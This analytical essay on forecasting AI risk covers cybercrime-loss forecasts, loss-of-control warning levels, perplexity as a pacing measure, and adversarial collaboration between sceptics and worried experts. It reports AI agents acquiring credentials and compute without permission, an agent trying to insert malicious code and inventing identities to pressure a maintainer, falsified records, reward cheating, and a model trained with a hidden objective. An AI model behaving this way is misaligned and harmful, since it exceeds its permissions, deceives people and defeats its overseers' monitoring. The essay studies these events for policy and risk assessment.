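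The 2028 forecasts for rapid and slow progress are $15 billion apart, which is too small a gap to be decisive. If losses keep growing at the old rate, they will reach $43 billion, almost exactly halfway between the two forecasts. Even losses of $50 billion would be only modest evidence of rapid progress, because the forecasts are so uncertain. For 2031, the median expert sees a one-in-four chance that losses will reach at least $93 billion if progress is rapid, well above the central forecast of $70 billion. If the 2028 forecasts are equally uncertain, and their errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, losses of $50 billion are only 1.4 times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. That result would raise the probability of rapid progress from 50% to 59%. If the 2028 forecasts are half as uncertain, the ratio is about 4 and the probability rises to 81%.

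The FBI's total of reported cybercrime losses could not show that a national catastrophe was near, however high or low it was, because it mostly measures fraud. In 2024, investment scams accounted for $6.6 billion of the $16.6 billion total, while victims reported only $12.5 million in losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. A ransomware attack that year on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, cost its owner about $3 billion. The FBI's ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs, so an attack that stopped hospitals across the country might barely change it.

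Like LEAP's other forecasts, these compare slow progress with rapid progress, so they don't test the claim about haste either.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack by listing in advance what an enemy would have to do first, such as moving fuel and field hospitals towards a border. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to AI. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. It defines six warning levels, based on where these behaviours appear and how often.

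| Level | What investigators have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | Behaviours in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
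| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large |

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2, because the behaviour had moved from tests into real systems and all the cases involved acquiring resources without permission.

Level 2 looks too low for one of them, a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The think tank itself counted three of the seven behaviours in this case, which matches one of the four descriptions of Level 4. The case falls short if it has to meet all four, because such incidents were not widespread and the maintainer refused the code. It is unclear from the short version of the scale whether one is enough. Concealment also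 deserves another look, because METR later found falsified records in the Hugging Face case.

One careful analyst could therefore place a summer at Level 2 while another places the same summer at Level 4. This is a serious but fixable weakness in a warning system. The list of behaviours is still useful because investigators can use it to decide what to look for before anyone has been hurt.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks incidents by their consequences instead. An incident is a "deviation" if its harm falls short of the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. The Hugging Face attack would be a deviation. Loss of control is "bounded" if it causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. Ranking by consequences leaves less room for argument about past incidents, but it also gives less warning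 of future ones.

### Should companies pace themselves by perplexity?

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a new measure for pacing AI development. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions are on text it has not seen, and a lower score means better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

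Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured mostly on OpenAI's internal code. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. He expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability passes 50%. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to the software that reads a model's chain of thought.

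The measure is useful because a developer can follow it while a model is still training, long before anyone could use the model to attack a network. It also doesn't run out of hard questions, as an exam does. However, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small improvements near that minimum could bring large jumps in ability.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because they may split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average score of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 with an average of 1.0, they have predicted the passage equally well, because both scores total 200. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and way of splitting text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which would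 remove the problem for everyone, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic had not published its scores when Zvi wrote, and he thinks one reason could be American rules on what a company may say after selling shares.

Perplexity's most serious flaw is that it doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Zvi points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In that time, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning turned chatbots into agents that could write most of a program. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A company close to the limit today could stop pretraining and use its computers for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating.

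PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed no initial limit and no date. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing numbers that help its rivals, but a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. For now, perplexity would work better as a trigger for inspection than as a limit. When the score of a model in training falls below an agreed level, outside evaluators could test it for dangerous abilities, then test it again after reinforcement learning.

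## What findings should change the minds of each side?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for evidence that would bring their views closer together. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists who were worried about AI. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

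*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a later version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is far worse than a national catastrophe. These are the median answers.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
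|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of some severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, and little of that was due to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

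Each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. Both also thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

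The Institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the experiment is poor evidence about readers who haven't made up their minds. Scientists who collaborate with opponents on narrower questions seem to change their views more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About a third said they had changed their beliefs, a quarter said they hadn't, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Those opponents could run a study together and look at the result, whereas the AI forecasters would have to wait until 2030 for most of their answers. The survey probably overstates how well the method works, because it reached only people whose projects had been published or nearly finished.

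### The finding that would matter most

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The one that would most narrow the disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median worried participant's would stay at 25%. If it didn't happen, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to about 23%.

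Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning what evaluators find would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the worried member of the pair would change their estimate much more than the sceptic would. Most of the expected agreement comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing for years.

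Part of the crux has since come true. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents acquired credentials and computing resources that nobody had given them. But they did not copy themselves to other computers, and OpenAI eventually switched them all off, so the attack did not demonstrate the other two abilities. It didn't rule them out either, because agents trying to get a high test score had little reason to copy themselves.

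In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested many of the separate skills. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of poorly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running. Models have since become far better at breaking into networks. The July attack doesn't satisfy the crux, but the median sceptic's estimate of 1% now looks too low.

Some well-known people have changed their minds about AI. Geoffrey Hinton said in May 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long doubted this approach to AI, said that summer that its progress terrified him. Both men were reacting to what chatbots could do, not to a model evading control.

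It is harder to say whether sceptical forecasters have changed their views as a group. The 2023 project proposed asking the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament again in 2030, to see whether their median estimate of the probability of extinction had reached 5%. LEAP's superforecasters now think a major harm event by 2050 is likely, but a forecaster can expect an AI accident to kill 50 people and still think extinction is almost impossible.

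Because of that difference, a disaster might not settle the argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 3%, and would keep it at 3% if a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030. This is consistent, because an attack on that scale is weak evidence about extinction. It would be much better evidence about national harm, but the project had no question about that.

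Many popular arguments were not cruxes. The typical participant on either side would not have changed their estimate if American growth averaged 4% a year or if the government made testing compulsory. Both groups thought they would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. That is reasonable if those people have seen new evidence, but it could also keep both groups from changing their views if everyone waits for others on their own side to go first.

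### Why one finding seldom ends the argument

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should shift a belief. The new odds that the danger is real equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose a finding is five times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who gave the danger a 20% chance would raise that to about 56%, because odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 4. Someone who gave it 1% would raise that to about 5%, because odds of 1 to 99 become 5 to 99. The table shows the effect of further findings of the same strength.

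| Findings so far | Person who started at 20% | Person who started at 1% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 1 | 56% | 5% | 51 |
| 2 | 86% | 20% | 66 |
| 3 | 97% | 56% | 41 |

Both people respond correctly to each finding, yet after two they are more than three times as far apart as when they started. The worried person may think the sceptic is being stubborn, and the sceptic may think the worried person is panicking.

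The table assumes that the findings are independent. Three reports on the Hugging Face attack count as one piece of evidence for a general danger, because they all describe the same event. The table also assumes that both people accept the ratio of five. A sceptic who blames the attack on OpenAI's poor containment might say that it was almost as likely to happen if AI is easy to control as if it is hard to control. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the attack should barely change the sceptic's mind.

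A finding can also be powerful but too unlikely to be worth waiting for. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure the value of a possible finding by how much it should reduce a person's uncertainty on average:

value = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here p is the person's present belief, q is the chance of the finding, and p₁ and p₀ are what the person would believe with and without the finding. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

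For example, suppose a test raises the alarm 50% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. For someone who starts out thinking the danger is 20% likely to be real, running the test should remove about 15% of the uncertainty. Now suppose a second test raises the alarm 0.5% of the time if the danger is real and 0.1% if it isn't. An alarm from either test is equally strong evidence, since it is five times as likely if the danger is real. But running the second test should remove only about 0.1% of the uncertainty, because it will almost certainly not raise the alarm.

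The sceptics reacted this way to "escalating warning shots". Their median estimate would have risen to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they gave that a 0.25% chance. Good cruxes are hard to find, even with AI's help. When Dai and colleagues asked leading AI models to propose them for 293 prediction-market questions, the best models did only slightly better than choosing moments at random.

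Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in people's starting beliefs. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly keep disagreeing once each knows what the other now thinks. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people seldom have the same starting beliefs.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that the superforecasters' starting point deserves more trust. Superforecasters regularly find out when they have been too optimistic or too pessimistic, while specialists may never find out if they are too pessimistic. People who fear AI also tend to give higher odds to nuclear and biological disasters, which suggests that temperament partly shapes their estimates. But superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress,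 and practice at forecasting elections and wars may not help much with a new technology.

It would help to ask people for more than a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. One person might put the risk at 20% after years of study, while another might say 20% because they have no idea. The second person should usually change their estimate much more when good evidence arrives.

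### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

In a debate about the July attack, people might disagree about a fact (was the monitoring on?), a cause (did competition lead OpenAI to leave it off?) or a forecast (will agents do something worse by 2030?). They might also disagree about a definition (was it a loss of control?) or a value (how much medical progress is worth giving up for more safety?). Evidence can help with facts, causes and forecasts. It can't show how to define a word or how much to value safety, though people can agree on a definition or negotiate a compromise on safety.

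*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) applied this kind of sorting to the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show popular with AI researchers. AI models extracted each guest's arguments, compared the optimists with the pessimists, and looked for where their reasoning diverged. On existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, 11% values and 4% definitions.

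The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

If these proportions are right, evidence could in principle settle most of the dispute. But they describe what people said on one podcast, and guests may not give their real reasons. Human reviewers found no invented content in a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but AI models made the comparisons, and some disagreements fit more than one category. Definitions probably matter more for a national catastrophe than for extinction, because almost everyone knows what extinction means, while an event that kills 60 people is a catastrophe under only some definitions.

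Researchers also can't check a forecast until its date arrives, which is too late for the worst outcomes. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on causes, which they can study now.

### A test for each link

The claim has four links, from rivalry to national harm, and each needs its own test. The table lists results that should shift the views of fair-minded people on either side.

| Link | What to study | Result that counts for the claim | Result that counts against it |
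|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Companies' private forecasts of what first and second place are worth | They expect the winner to take most of the profit | They expect second place to pay nearly as well |
| Haste | Safety testing and staffing before and after a rival's release | Testing falls well short of the plan after a rival's release, but not at other times | Testing follows the plan whatever rivals do |
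| Dangerous fault | Internal models, examined by outsiders | Outsiders find serious faults that a shortened or cancelled test would have caught | Over several models, outsiders find nothing serious that the company had missed |
| National harm | Attack exercises and recovery tests on real services | Attackers with AI could keep services down for days in several regions, and attackers without it could not | Operators restore service within hours, whichever tools the attackers use |

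To test for haste, researchers could compare models that a company released soon after a rival's surprise launch with models it released at quieter times in the same year. Keeping to one year matters because automation is shortening tests everywhere. The launch has to be a surprise because otherwise both companies might be hurrying to meet the same conference date.

Suppose testing is nine days shorter after a rival's launch, and testing times normally vary with a standard deviation of ten days. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 20 releases that followed a rival's launch and 20 that didn't. Five companies with eight releases each would provide these in a year, but a single company would take years. Researchers should count testers as well as days, because a company could keep to a 40-day schedule while moving half its testers to product work.

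The 2026 pauses are natural experiments that offer another way to check whether companies were rushing. If a company finds serious problems in the extra time that its original plan would have missed, it had been going too fast. If it finds nothing new, the original plan was probably adequate, at least for faults its tests can detect.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining is a better experiment than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic said that no incident had prompted it. A company that stops after an accident will almost certainly find something to repair, and its next few months may look better only because the accident was unusually bad. Anthropic could make its delay more informative by giving outside evaluators the testing plan it would have followed without the delay, so that they could work out which discoveries depended on the extra time.

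Outsiders looking for dangerous faults need more than chat access to a model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Evaluators should also choose which internal models to examine and when, so that a company can't prepare one well-behaved model for inspection.

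Finding a fault isn't enough to support the claim about racing. If no known test could have revealed the fault, the company didn't miss it by hurrying, although more years of research might have produced such a test. Evaluators should therefore record which planned check, if any, would have caught each fault and whether the company ran it.

Exercises are useful for judging national harm when they continue after the break-in. In November 2018 DARPA, the American military's research agency, had engineers try to restart an isolated power grid on Plum Island, off New York, while another team attacked it. A similar exercise could randomly give some attacking teams the latest AI and others only ordinary tools, then measure how long each service stays down. Comparing the two groups would show how much AI helps attackers, and whether the outages last long enough for that help to matter.

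Suppose that in an exercise, a water company recovers in three hours from ordinary attackers and in five from attackers with AI. AI has made the attack worse, but nowhere near catastrophic. If the times are three hours and six days, the result should worry even a committed sceptic. If the exercise involved only one company, six days would be an underestimate, because a national attack would stretch repair crews.

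Ideally, people on both sides would sign the table's predictions, with exact thresholds, before anyone collects the data. Otherwise a worried person could dismiss a quick recovery by saying the attackers were too weak, and a sceptic could dismiss a slow one by calling the exercise unrealistic.

### What would have happened at a slower pace?

No observation can directly show what would have happened if the industry had moved more slowly. After an AI-assisted attack on a country's hospitals, investigators could study the attack, the model and the company's decisions, but they couldn't observe how the hospitals would have fared with two more years to protect themselves.

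Accident investigators have the same difficulty, and they usually deal with it by asking about one decision instead of the whole course of events. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster had recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them.

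The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster compared earlier flights, since it could not relaunch the shuttle on a warmer day. Only 4 of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had shown heat damage to the seals, while every colder launch had. This comparison, laboratory tests of the cold rubber and the record of the engineers' objections made a strong case that waiting would have saved the crew. But waiting would not have repaired the faulty joint, which NASA had to redesign before the shuttle flew again. A pause in AI development could likewise postpone a disaster without preventing it, if nobody uses the time to fix the underlying problem.

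Investigators can also re-create a decision. After birds disabled both engines of an airliner over New York in January 2009, its captain landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board had pilots in simulators try to reach an airport instead, and they succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts. But those pilots knew what was coming and turned at once. When the investigators added a 35-second delay for the crew to understand the problem and decide what to do, the attempt failed. A fair comparison has to leave people in the imagined history as surprised and uncertain as they were in the real one.

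Investigators could study the July attack in the same way. They could run OpenAI's later monitoring software on the saved records, mixed with millions of ordinary ones, and have staff who didn't know about the test respond to the alerts. If the staff responded soon enough to have stopped the agents, the missing monitor mattered. Emails and meeting notes might then show whether OpenAI had left it off to keep ahead of a rival or because nobody had thought to turn it on.

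That method can establish that haste contributed to a particular accident, as it did at Boeing, but not that a slower industry would have been safer overall, because a change of pace alters too many things at once. Defenders would have more time to repair their systems, but developers of downloadable models and companies in China would also have more time to catch up. Two people could accept the same result for all four links and still disagree about whether a two-year delay would have prevented the attack on the hospitals or postponed it.
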